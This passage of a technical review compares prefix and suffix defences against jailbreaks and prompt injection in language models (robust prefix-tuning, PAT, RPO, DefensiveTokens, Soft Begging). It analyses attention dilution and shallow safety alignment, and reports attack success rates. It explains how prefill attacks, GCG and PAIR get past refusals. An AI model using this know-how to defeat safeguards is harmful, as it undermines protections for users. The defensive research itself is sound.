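$$\frac{(1.0 - 0.3) \times 60}{1{,}821} \approx 0.023 \text{ seconds}.$$

The table repeats this calculation for the other datasets. Its last column shows the total overhead of 300 corrections, one for each token of a 300-token answer.

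| Dataset | Test inputs | GPU minutes, without → with | Slowdown | Extra per input | 300 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.3 → 1.0 | 3.3 times | 23 ms | 6.9 s |
| AG's News | 7,600 | 1.2 → 6.5 | 5.4 times | 42 ms | 12.6 s |
| SNLI | 10,000 | 0.7 → 6.5 | 9.3 times | 35 ms | 10.4 s |

The published times are rounded to a tenth of a minute, so the SST-2 figure could be between 20 and 26 milliseconds. Retuning at every token would add about 7 seconds to an answer from a model with 345 million parameters. This estimate assumes the text stays as short as a film review. A chat model with 7 billion parameters is about 20 times larger, and if tuning time grew in proportion to size, retuning at every token would add more than two minutes on the same hardware. Six corrections, one every 50 tokens, would add only about 0.14 seconds on the small model.

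These are averages over batches, so they don't measure how long a user waits. If a batch held 50 reviews, 23 milliseconds per review would delay all 50 results by 1.15 seconds. A request processed alone would probably need more than 23 milliseconds, because it would leave much of the card idle.

On SST-2, adversarial training took 1,770 GPU minutes and ordinary prefix-tuning took 370. On SNLI, adversarial training took about 11 days and prefix-tuning about 23 hours. The second prefix adds time to each request, and on SST-2 this would cancel out the 1,400 minutes saved in training after about 3.6 million reviews. A busy spam filter could reach that number quickly. The operator also has to collect the reference activations and fit the manifolds once beforehand, which took 1 minute for SST-2, 70 for AG's News and 721 for SNLI, though sampling the training examples would shorten this.

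### Batches of unrelated requests

Tuning one second prefix for a whole batch is reasonable for a classifier, because the task is the same for every input, but there is little reason to think that one prefix would suit a whole batch in a chat service. That batch may include a translation, a poem and a legal question, and the model may be generating the first token of one answer and the three-hundredth of another.

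A shared prefix also lets one user's request affect another's answer. If the norm in the tuning loss is the root of the summed squares, a request ten units from the manifold influences the prefix ten times as strongly as a request one unit away. A hostile request would therefore dominate the tuning, and the other users in the batch would get a prefix fitted mainly to the attack. Yang and Liu's tests on mixed traffic avoided this by never putting altered and unaltered sentences in the same batch.

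The obvious remedy is to give each request its own second prefix, and the model can still process the requests in one batch. A prefix for GPT-2 medium takes 1.9 MB, so storage is a minor obstacle at that size. Accuracy might suffer, though. When Yang and Liu went from full batches to single inputs on AG's News, accuracy fell from 53.91% to 46.47% under word substitution and from 76.47% to 73.08% under universal triggers, but rose from 24.93% to 35.82% under look-alike characters.

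Yang and Liu's fixed normalisation, which subtracts the training data's average, may recover some of this accuracy. On SST-2, it raised single-input accuracy under universal triggers from 73.09% to 87.92% but lowered accuracy under look-alike characters from 43.99% to 40.25%. The fixed average works because all the reviews share the same task and answer marker. An average over translations, poems and legal questions would be a poor baseline for any of them.

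### Dilution

Even a prefix that never changes may lose influence as the text gets longer. Attention weights at each position sum to one, so the prefix has to share them with everything the user and the model have written. Suppose $m$ prefix positions compete with $T$ text tokens, all the text tokens have the same attention score, and each prefix position scores $s$ higher. The prefix then receives a share

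$$\alpha = \frac{m e^{s}}{m e^{s} + T}.$$

With equal scores ($s = 0$), ten prefix positions receive 10/110, or 9.1%, of the attention alongside 100 tokens of text, but 0.5% alongside 2,000 tokens.

| Score advantage $s$ | 100 text tokens | 400 text tokens | 2,000 text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 42.5% | 15.6% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 66.8% | 33.4% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 78.8% | 42.6% |

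The middle column shows a 100-token request followed by a 300-token answer, so dilution happens within a single reply as well as over a long conversation.

Training can reduce the effect by giving the prefix keys that score highly. Because the scores pass through an exponential, an advantage of only 3 restores the prefix's share beside 2,000 tokens to 9.1%. But a constant advantage large enough for a long text is too large for a short one. With an advantage of $s = 5$, the prefix takes 42.6% of the attention beside 2,000 tokens and 93.7% beside 100, leaving hardly any for the request. A real prefix is more flexible than this, since its scores depend on the query at each position and real text tokens do not all score alike. However, training only on short examples provides no signal for learning the right strength for long ones.

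In their work on PrefixMemory-Tuning, Wang and colleagues likewise expect a prefix to have little influence when the input is much longer than the prefix. They found that lengthening the prefix moved the model's attention further from its original pattern. Longer prefixes add little computing time, because graphics cards compute attention over all the prefix positions in parallel. But Li and Liang found that performance improved only up to about 200 positions for summaries and 10 for table descriptions, then fell slightly.

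Ordinary written prompts have a related problem. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tests whether chatbots keep following their system prompt over long conversations. It documents *instruction drift*, in which the prompted behaviour fades as the dialogue continues, including an example from GPT-3.5. It also measures strong *attention decay*, meaning that the model attends less and less to the system prompt, and shows mathematically that, in an idealised model, the range of possible outputs grows over time.

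The researchers suspect that attention decay causes the drift. Their remedy, split-softmax, increases the model's attention to the system prompt during use and requires no training. It gave a better trade-off between stable behaviour and general performance than two alternatives, which supports their hypothesis but does not prove it. An operator could use the same idea to strengthen a defensive prefix if the serving software allows changes to the attention calculation. Models newer than GPT-3.5 may drift less, but they also handle much longer texts, which could make dilution worse.

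### What a prefix can change in one attention layer

A prefix would still have limits even if it received more attention. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) showed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that, within one attention layer, a prefix cannot change which parts of the text receive more attention than others.

The derivation is short. Let $e_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ be the attention score that position $i$ gives to text token $j$. Without a prefix, the attention weight is

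$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp(e_{it})}.$$

Now add one prefix position, numbered 0, with key $k_0$ and value $v_0$. The weight on token $j$ becomes

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\exp(e_{i0}) + \sum_{t \le i} \exp(e_{it})} = (1 - \alpha_i)\, a_{ij},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight on the prefix. The numerator is the same as before, and the larger denominator shrinks every text token's weight by the same factor. For any two text tokens $j$ and $l$,

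$$\frac{a'_{ij}}{a'_{il}} = \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{il}} .$$

Suppose a malicious trigger, a verb and a noun receive attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix that takes half the attention reduces them to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The trigger still gets twice the weight of the verb and six times that of the noun.

For a single prefix position, the formula given earlier for the layer's output reduces to

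$$o'_i = (1 - \alpha_i)\, o_i + \alpha_i v_0 .$$

The text affects how strongly the output moves towards $v_0$, but $v_0$ itself is fixed. A prefix of ten positions provides ten such vectors, so the added term can vary within at most ten dimensions. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes did not make use of even these dimensions, because the model divided its attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input. They suggest that each prefix vector has two competing functions, attracting attention and setting the direction in which the output moves.

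To see how this affects learning, they trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a one-position prefix achieved 0%. Sorting in descending order requires the model to attend to the largest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse its existing pattern of attending to the smallest first.

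Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another one-layer model on a mixture of four tasks: sorting upwards, sorting downwards, adding one to every digit and adding two to every digit. Without any indication of the task, the model gave the right answer about a quarter of the time. A suitable prefix raised accuracy to between 90% and 98% on each task. In a 40-layer model, a ten-position prefix achieved 93% accuracy on a new combination of skills, sorting and then adding one. But it reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred.

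This suggests that a defensive prefix can trigger a refusal that the model learned in safety training, but may be unable to teach the model to recognise a harm it cannot already distinguish. Attackers face a similar limit. Petrov and colleagues argue that successful adversarial prompts bring out abilities that alignment has masked but not removed. On that view, a defensive prefix and a jailbreak push the frozen model towards opposing behaviours that it already has.

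### Deeper models and universal approximation

The result for one layer does not mean that a prefix leaves attention unchanged throughout a deep model. The added vector becomes part of the next layer's input and can change the attention scores there. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two consecutive attention layers, leaving out the feed-forward networks and other components between them. Let $H$ be the matrix that the second layer uses to compare two positions, and let $o_i$ and $o_j$ be their outputs from the first layer without a prefix. With a prefix, and apart from a scaling constant, the second-layer score is

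$$\alpha_i \alpha_j\, v_0^\top H v_0 + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\, o_i^\top H v_0 + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\, v_0^\top H o_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\, o_i^\top H o_j .$$

The term $v_0^\top H o_j$ can be large for some text tokens and small for others, so the prefix can change their relative attention in the second layer. It could lower the scores of all tokens that share some feature. The prefix cannot change $H$, the learned rule for comparing one piece of text with another, but full fine-tuning can.

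This explains how Yang and Liu's second prefix could even out the top layer's attention over an attacked review. They left out the prefix's share of the attention and rescaled the rest. If the prefix had acted only within that layer, this would have restored the original weights exactly, so the change must have come from the layers below. Wang and colleagues also found that prefix-tuning significantly changed attention patterns in large language models, although the tuned models performed badly.

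In the counting task, however, the prefix failed even with a deeper model. Petrov and colleagues taught the task to a four-layer model in two ways, with the same number of trainable parameters. LoRA, applied only to the feed-forward networks, reached 92% accuracy, while a prefix of 12 positions reached 0%. These are small models and artificial tasks, and the researchers leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models.

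In a later paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove a result that seems at first to contradict their earlier one. They show that a prefix on a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function. The precise version, given in the paper's list of contributions, concerns smooth functions on a hypersphere, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a sphere's surface. For functions from one sequence to another, the construction needs a number of layers that grows linearly with sequence length. The paper also bounds how long the prefix must be for a given precision.

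The two results are compatible, because the universality proof shows only that a prefix can steer some transformers in this way. It does not show that GPT-2 or any given chat model is one of them. The 2023 paper gives a simple example of a model that is not, in which a feed-forward network erases all information about the input and no prefix can restore it. Depth is another obstacle, since a construction whose depth grows with the length of the text would need far more than GPT-2 medium's 24 layers for a document of thousands of tokens.

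Other theoretical work is similar. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove that some sufficiently strong transformer can approximate any function in a broad class when given the right prompt. They also construct datasets that a given single layer cannot memorise, however long the prompt. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that some finite transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) lists approximating discrete functions by prompting as unexplored, which is relevant here because language is made of discrete tokens.

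A different line of theory starts from what the model has learned. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data. A prompt then acts as evidence about which task is at hand:

$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{task})\, P(\text{task}).$$

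Evidence in a prompt can make a familiar task almost certain, but it cannot raise the probability of a task that started at zero. Genewein and colleagues conclude that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights. Both this conclusion and the sorting experiments suggest that a defence is more likely to work if it calls up an existing behaviour than if it needs a new one.

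### How deep safety behaviour reaches into an answer

Refusal is the most useful of these existing behaviours for a defender, and it seems to depend heavily on how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) studies the base and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama-2 and reports that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. The paper links this to several kinds of attack and proposes protecting the model's token probabilities at those positions during later fine-tuning.

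Safety training that affects only the opening of an answer can seem to protect the whole answer, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose training reduces the probability of a compliant opening to one in a thousand, but leaves the model 90% likely to continue harmfully after that opening. In ordinary use, the harmful answer almost never appears, but an attacker who can supply the opening succeeds 90% of the time. This is called a *prefill attack*. *Prefix Guidance* does the reverse by supplying the opening of a refusal.

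Tuning the prefix once, before the first token, therefore has some promise, at least against jailbreaks. If the tuned prefix produces a refusal, the refusal enters the context and makes further refusal likely, so the prefix need not control each remaining token. But if the model starts to comply, that opening makes further compliance likely in the same way. DRO trains its prefix on activations at the last input token, and its loss has no term that rewards switching to a refusal later in the answer.

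Training can extend the safety effect to later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 rejected answers, up to token 128. Staged training gave about three times as much total suppression as DPO in all three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with DPO. The staged models also withstood prefill attacks better. The rejected answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so the advantage may be smaller on unfamiliar answers. The method also changes the model's weights, which a prefix defence must leave unchanged.

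*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead triggers the safety behaviour again in the middle of an answer. It reuses the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This marker is normally the last thing a chat model receives before it answers, so refusals normally begin there. When the researchers inserted it again partway through a harmful answer, the model began to refuse, even after a jailbreak had produced harmful text. An operator can repeat the insertion at intervals and stop the answer if the model refuses.

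The marker also makes the activations easier to interpret. As an answer grew longer, activations at the inserted marker separated harmful from harmless content more and more clearly, while those at the last generated token stayed mixed. Like the answer marker in Yang and Liu's classifier, the inserted marker puts the same token at the measured position, whatever the model has just written. A developer could in principle collect reference activations at the marker at several depths and apply the distance loss to them.

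Inserting a marker also takes much less computation than retuning a prefix. The marker comes after the existing text, so the stored keys and values remain valid, and the operator can remove it after the check and continue from the same store. With a five-token marker, six checks would process 30 extra positions, while rebuilding the store six times would process 1,350. The theoretical limits may also differ, since Petrov and colleagues note that their results do not necessarily cover prompts placed after the text, because the activations at those positions depend on everything before them.

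The approach still relies on the model's existing safety training, and it responds by stopping the answer. Stopping works for a jailbreak if the user has not already read the harmful part, but it does not help someone whose translation has lost a "not", because the model would have to find the missing word and continue translating.

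## Can one prefix trained in advance defend a chat model?

A developer trains a *static prefix* once and uses it unchanged for every request, so it does not have to be retuned in the middle of an answer. Because training ends before any real attack arrives, the training data must contain attacks similar to those the model will face, along with the answer the model should give to each. Those answers strongly affect which attacks the prefix can stop.

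### One loss for attacks, another for ordinary requests

Let $\delta$ be the defensive tokens or vectors. A general form of the training problem is

$$\min_\delta\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log p(y_{\text{safe}} \mid \delta, A^*(x))\big] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[-\log p(y_{\text{help}} \mid \delta, x')\big].$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $A^*(x)$ is the same request after the worst attack the training program found, and $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the answer the developer wants, usually a refusal. In the second term, $x'$ is a harmless request and $y_{\text{help}}$ is a helpful answer to it. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the harmless requests count.

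Without the second term, a prefix that makes the model refuse everything would score very well. Suppose prefix A has an average loss of 0.1 on attacks and 2.0 on harmless requests, while prefix B has 0.5 and 1.2. With $\alpha = 0$, the losses on harmless requests have no effect, and A has the lower total. A is still lower with $\alpha = 0.2$, at 0.48 to B's 0.64, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ B is lower, at 0.85 to A's 1.05.

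The worst attack depends on the prefix, because an attacker tries to overcome whatever defence is in place:

$$A^*(x) = \arg\min_{A}\,\big[-\log p(y_{\text{harm}} \mid \delta, A(x))\big],$$

where $y_{\text{harm}}$ is the opening of an answer that complies. Training therefore alternates between the two sides. The program first holds the prefix fixed and changes the attack to make compliance more likely. It then holds the attack fixed and changes the prefix to make $y_{\text{safe}}$ more likely, and so on. This is adversarial training, which Yang and Liu tried as a baseline for their classifier, except that the target is now a sentence instead of a label.

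*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) calls its version of this problem a minimax. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls its version "min-min", which is more accurate. In a minimax problem, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. Here the attacker and defender minimise different losses, so the attack with the lowest attacker loss may not be the one with the highest defender loss.

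Suppose the model gives the compliant opening with probability 10% and the target refusal with probability 20% under one attack, and with probabilities 5% and 1% under another. (The remaining probability goes to other wordings.) The attacker's rule selects the first attack, although the defender's loss is much higher under the second, at $-\log 0.01 = 4.6$ compared with $-\log 0.2 = 1.6$. The attacker's rule may still be the better measure of danger, since a model that rarely uses the target refusal may be refusing in other words. But the prefix is then trained against the attack that makes one particular compliant wording most likely, which may not be the most dangerous attack.

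### Training a model to refuse

Mo and colleagues' method, Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), produces a hard prefix of 15 tokens that the operator puts before the user's text. They trained it on 25 harmful requests from AdvBench, alternating for 100 rounds between updating the prefix and updating a 20-token attack string. For the safe answers, they used the model's own replies to the same requests without an attack. For the second term of the loss, they used 100 prompts from MS MARCO, a dataset of questions people had typed into Bing.

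Zhou and colleagues' Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) has no second term, so in effect $\alpha = 0$. It produces a suffix of 20 ordinary tokens, which the operator places after the user's text. Training also used 25 AdvBench requests but three kinds of attack: GCG, PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks. Every 50 steps, the program applied whichever attack made compliance most likely with the current suffix. Zhou and colleagues used several attacks because they thought training against GCG alone, as PAT does, might limit protection against others.

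PAT's own results show little sign of such a limit. On Vicuna-7B, PAT cut AutoDAN's success rate from 72% to 5% and PAIR's from 79% to 1%, although its training included neither attack. The table shows average success rates over five attacks in which the attackers did not know the prefix. It also shows scores on two tests of general ability, MT-bench, which rates conversations of several turns from 1 to 10, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Each cell gives the result without PAT, then with it.

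| Model | Attack success (%) | MT-bench | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 70.8 → 1.8 | 6.55 → 6.68 | 51.2 → 50.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.6 → 0.8 | 6.75 → 6.78 | 50.5 → 50.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.2 → 2.6 | 8.39 → 8.06 | 64.6 → 60.8 |
| GPT-4 | 15.2 → 0.8 | 9.32 → 8.77 | 78.8 → 77.3 |

Mo and colleagues had no access to the internals of the two GPT models, so they trained that prefix on two sizes of Vicuna and transferred it. Transfer also worked between open models, where a prefix trained on Llama-3-8B reduced GCG's success on Vicuna-7B from 92% to 2%. Xu and colleagues nevertheless list PAT as a model-specific defence that requires access to the model's internals. That describes the training, but an operator can use the finished prefix with any model that accepts text, which is the usual advantage of a hard prefix over a soft one.

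General ability scores fell more on the GPT models than on the open ones. On the open models, MT-bench scores rose slightly, by 0.03 and 0.13. Mo and colleagues attribute this to better coding and reasoning, but differences this small could easily be noise. Smaller values of the weight $\alpha$ gave more robustness but lower MMLU scores. Lengthening the prefix had a similar effect, bringing attack success close to zero but eventually harming the model's general ability.

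These tests have two weaknesses. Mo and colleagues took both the training and test requests from AdvBench, so the prefix faced no new style of harmful request. The harmless training questions came from web searches, which rarely include safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. A prefix could refuse those questions and still do well on typical search questions, MT-bench and MMLU.

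Zhou and colleagues tested RPO on a wider range of requests. They optimised one suffix on Llama-2-7B and used it on every model. The first column of the next table gives PAIR's success rate on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and the second gives the average success rate of six attacks on the 400 in HarmBench.

| Model | PAIR on JailbreakBench (%) | Six attacks on HarmBench (%) | MT-bench |
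|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82 → 16 | 48.0 → 29.6 | 6.57 → 5.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 → 0 | 9.7 → 3.2 | 6.18 → 6.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 → 6 | 27.2 → 18.5 | 8.32 → 7.81 |
| GPT-4 | 50 → 6 | 19.2 → 15.7 | 9.32 → 9.20 |

The suffix looks very strong on JailbreakBench, where it reduced GCG's success to zero on all six models tested. It helped much less on HarmBench. Unfamiliar attacks don't fully explain the difference, because PAIR was used in training and appears in both tests. Against GPT-4, the suffix cut PAIR's success from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench but only from 33.8% to 31.2% on HarmBench. HarmBench includes kinds of request missing from the training data, such as copyright infringement, and the two tests use different judges. Zhou and colleagues accept that generalising to new attacks and behaviours is hard.

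The hand-written jailbreaks are another exception. Although they were also in the training set, their success rate on Vicuna fell only from 79% to 70%, whereas having a model rephrase the request reduced it to 15%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna has too little safety training for the suffix to draw on. They also found that optimising a defensive suffix took about an eighth of the computation needed for a GCG attack string, which they attribute to the models' existing tendency to refuse. Both results fit the view that a prefix mostly elicits behaviour the frozen model already has.

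The two papers' results are not comparable. GCG's success rate against undefended GPT-3.5 is 92% in Mo and colleagues' tests, but 34% and 42.6% in Zhou and colleagues' two tests. Because these baselines differ so much, the final rates of 4% for PAT and 0% for RPO on JailbreakBench don't show which defence is better.

Zhou and colleagues also present a theoretical guarantee, but it adds little. Their first proposition is that RPO cannot weaken protection on the data and attacks used in training. This assumes that the search ends with a suffix at least as good as no suffix. They write that protection may decline against an unknown attacker if it is stronger than the one used in training, but the bound they print adds the term $np$ to the guaranteed improvement instead of subtracting it. Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $p$ is the probability that the new attacker is stronger.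 With $n = 25$ and $p = 0.5$, the term is 12.5, but a success rate cannot fall by more than 1.

### What a refusal target leaves out

Free text has no correct label, but a refusal can serve as the target for harmful requests because the same refusal suits almost any of them. The developer therefore doesn't need to collect ideal answers, and a couple of dozen requests are enough for training.

It also removes most of the difficulty of long outputs. Suppose a refusal has ten tokens, the first has probability 0.2, and each of the other nine has probability 0.98 once the sentence is under way. The loss is then

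$$-\log 0.2 - 9 \log 0.98 \approx 1.61 + 0.18 = 1.79,$$

and the first token accounts for about 90% of it. The prefix mainly has to win a choice between refusing and answering at the start of the reply, which is close to the task of a classifier with two labels and one output position. This explains how defences of this kind can be so small and so quick to train.

RPO fits this description most closely. Zhou and colleagues formally define the safe output as the one with the highest reward under human preferences, which could in principle be a corrected translation or a summary that ignores a planted instruction. In training, however, all the requests were harmful and the target was a refusal. The loss has no term to protect ordinary answers, so the method relies on the model's existing behaviour to preserve them. Zhou and colleagues saw no unnecessary refusals, but the model sometimes mentioned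 the suffix in its answer, mainly when the request was short, so they suggest applying the suffix only to longer requests.

PAT's second term does train on full answers to ordinary questions, but none of those questions contains an attack. No training example pairs a harmless request and an attack with the usual answer, so the prefix learns to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) and the newer soft-token method in *The Safety Operator* (2026) make the same division between harmful and harmless requests.

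This division suits jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. When an attack plants instructions, causes mistranslations or makes answers needlessly long, a refusal fails an innocent user, so the target has to be an answer.

### Training on the answer the user asked for

Ostermann, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Begging*, propose such a target. The name refers to the common practice of "begging" a model, in plain words, to ignore any harmful instructions that follow. They would replace the words with a soft prompt trained on sets of four items: a clean prompt, a corrupted version of it, and the model's output for each. The soft prompt learns to produce the clean output from the corrupted prompt:

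$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y_{\text{clean}} \mid \delta, x_{\text{corrupt}})\big].$$

Using the clean output as the target covers more cases than using a refusal, because the clean output can be either an answer or a refusal, depending on which is right. If the corruption is an instruction planted in a document, the clean output is the translation or summary the user wanted. If it is a jailbreak wrapped around a harmful request, the clean output is the model's response to the bare request, which for a safety-trained model is normally a refusal.

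However, the proposal is only an extended abstract and reports no experiments. Ostermann and colleagues assume that control through learned vectors will always be more effective than control through text. They also suggest training a separate soft prompt for each type of attack, then either combining the prompts or having a filter choose the right one for each request.

A year later, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, built and tested a defence along the same lines. They place five trained vectors before the whole input. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this amounts to about 20,000 numbers. Training used 51,000 examples of ordinary instructions, half of them unchanged and half with an injected instruction of one of two fixed kinds. The target in both halves was the answer that the undefended model had given to the clean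 version. Written in the form used above, the loss is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(f(x) \mid \delta, x)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(f(x) \mid \delta, \tilde{x})\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the undefended model's answer to the clean input $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ is the input with an injection. The first half keeps ordinary answers as they were, and the second asks for the same answer in spite of the attack. There is no search for the worst attack.

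The model's own answer to the clean input replaces the missing label, so the developer doesn't need to know the best answer. The defence will reproduce the model's mistakes, but its purpose is to undo the attacker's influence rather than improve the model. The method does require pairs of clean and altered inputs, which a developer can easily create by inserting instructions into ordinary documents.

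Chen and colleagues tested the vectors on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training a separate set for each. The table gives averages over the four models. The first five rows show the percentage of injected instructions the model followed, and the last shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers on a general test to those of an older GPT-4 model. The "sandwich" defence repeats the user's instruction after the document, and StruQ fine-tunes all the model's weights on the same kind of data.

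| Test | No defence | Sandwich | DefensiveTokens | StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 74.6 | 68.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| SEP | 79.6 | 64.3 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| TaskTracker | 27.0 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CyberSecEval2 | 40.5 | 39.6 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| InjecAgent (use of tools) | 26.6 | 12.8 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| General answers preferred | 29.8 | 29.9 | 29.7 | 28.1 |

Five vectors perform almost as well as full fine-tuning on most of these tests, with no visible loss of quality on average. The test instructions and injections did not overlap with the training data, and TaskTracker places the injection at varying points in the document. Results varied more on InjecAgent, where the model works with retrieved data and can call external services. Three of the models followed fewer than 3% of the injections, but Qwen2.5-7B followed 15.8%, down from 23.5%. All of these attacks used fixed wording, and an attacker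 who optimises against the vectors succeeds far more often.

The measure of success is only whether the model obeyed the attacker. On AlpacaFarm, an attack counts as successful if the reply begins with the word "hacked", so a reply that ignored both the attacker and the user would count as a success for the defence. Although the training target goes beyond refusal, these percentages don't show how often a user under attack received the right answer. Comparing the answers with and without the injection would test that directly.

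Further experiments show that the results are sensitive to where the vectors are placed and how they are trained. When Chen and colleagues moved five vectors from the start of the input to the end, no injections on AlpacaFarm succeeded, but the share of comparisons the model's answers won fell from 28.5% to 5.1%. They also tried a harder objective that rewards the right answer and penalises the attacker's, which is a standard defence with full fine-tuning or LoRA. Training a single vector this way blocked every attack but reduced the share of comparisons won from 28.4% to 18.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few vectors are not enough to learn this objective.

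They credit the advantage over written prompts to the much larger space of continuous vectors, and note that the trained vectors are over 100 times larger than those of real tokens (the absolute values of the coordinates sum to 4,332, against 34). But most of that size was there before training. Each vector started as 4,096 random values from a standard normal distribution, and the absolute values of that many draws sum to about 3,270. Starting from large random vectors still worked better than starting from the vectors of real words.

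A written prompt optimised on the same data did badly. On Llama-3-8B it cut the rate at which the model followed SEP's injections from 79.1% to 3.5%, but the share of preferred answers on that test fell from 50.0% to 1.1%. On Qwen2.5-7B it did not reduce the rate of following injections at all. The prompt came from a language model that proposed rewordings, a much coarser search than PAT's token-by-token method, so a better hard prefix against injections may exist.

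Chen and colleagues state that DefensiveTokens do not protect against jailbreaks, because the method assumes that the user is honest and the attack comes from a document. This limit follows from the training data, in which the model should always carry out the user's instruction. A chat service that reads web pages for anonymous users faces both kinds of attack. Placing one trained prefix after another may not stop both, since each was trained without the other present. Soft Begging would cover both with one objective, but it has not been tested.

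### Independent tests

The results above all come from the people who designed the defences. Hong and colleagues tested RPO independently on five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, using 20 attacks and 100 harmful requests. All five models were newer than Llama-2, on which Zhou and colleagues had optimised the RPO suffix. Under the main judge, a language model that sees only the answer, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 37.9% to 41.2% with RPO.

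The size of the effect depends on the judge. The next table gives the change in percentage points, where a negative number means fewer harmful answers.

| Judge | Change with RPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (main judge) | +3.2 | +2.1 to +4.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Refusal-phrase matching | −2.0 | −3.5 to −0.7 |

Even under the most favourable judge, which is also the crudest, the improvement was only 2 points. This is much smaller than the drop from 76% to 6% that Zhou and colleagues reported for PAIR on GPT-3.5, and closer to their results on HarmBench with GPT-4.

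The small average increase in harmful answers combines large changes in both directions. According to the main judge, RPO turned safe answers into harmful ones on 17.7% of all the attacked requests. Since the net increase was 3.2 points, it must have turned about 14.5% from harmful to safe. On plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, 19.5% changed from safe to harmful. These models had answered about 64% of such requests safely without the defence, so the suffix made roughly three in ten of those safe answers harmful. Random sampling can't be the cause, because the models always chose their most probable token.

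One possible explanation is that a GCG attack also places optimised tokens with no readable meaning after a request. On a model they were not designed for, such tokens may disrupt a refusal as easily as they trigger one. Differences between the original suffix and the tested configuration could also contribute, and Hong and colleagues limit their conclusions to the settings they tested.

RPO also worsened performance on ordinary tasks more than the MMLU scores in the original paper suggest. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on multiple-choice questions and by 7.2 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions in free text. Refusals of harmless open-ended requests rose by 2.8 points. In the same comparison, PrimeGuard, which assesses the risk of each request and routes it accordingly, reduced harmful answers from 37.9% to 6.9% but lowered IFEval accuracy by 9.9 points.

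Mo and colleagues, who did not design DRO and were promoting a rival defence, PAT, tested both on Vicuna-7B. DRO reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 70.8% to 10.0%, while PAT reduced it to 1.8%. DRO stopped nearly all GCG attacks but let through 22% of AutoDAN attacks and 12% of PAIR attacks. This test is better evidence that a static soft prefix can help than Zheng and colleagues' own GCG test of DRO, because its attacks worked well on the undefended model, whereas the attack strings in Zheng and colleagues' test barely raised compliance.

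Hong and colleagues' results show that a fixed defence can weaken some attacks and strengthen others. RPO lowered the success rate of two attacks by 36.2 points each, including GPTFuzzer, which generates variants of known jailbreaks. It raised the success rate of four others by 14.6 to 25.5 points, including GCG, which had been part of RPO's training and which the original suffix had stopped completely on JailbreakBench, though not on HarmBench.

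## Can the prefix be fitted to each request?

Robust prefix-tuning computes a new prefix for each batch of inputs, or for a single input. PAT, RPO and DRO each add the same tokens or vectors to every request. Obidov and colleagues' Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO) again adapts the defence to each request, using a small network to compute a defensive vector from the frozen model's activations for that request.

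### Computing a vector from the request

The developer first chooses a layer. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the frozen model, record the activation at the last input token in every layer, and compare each harmful prompt with each harmless one. The score of layer $l$ is

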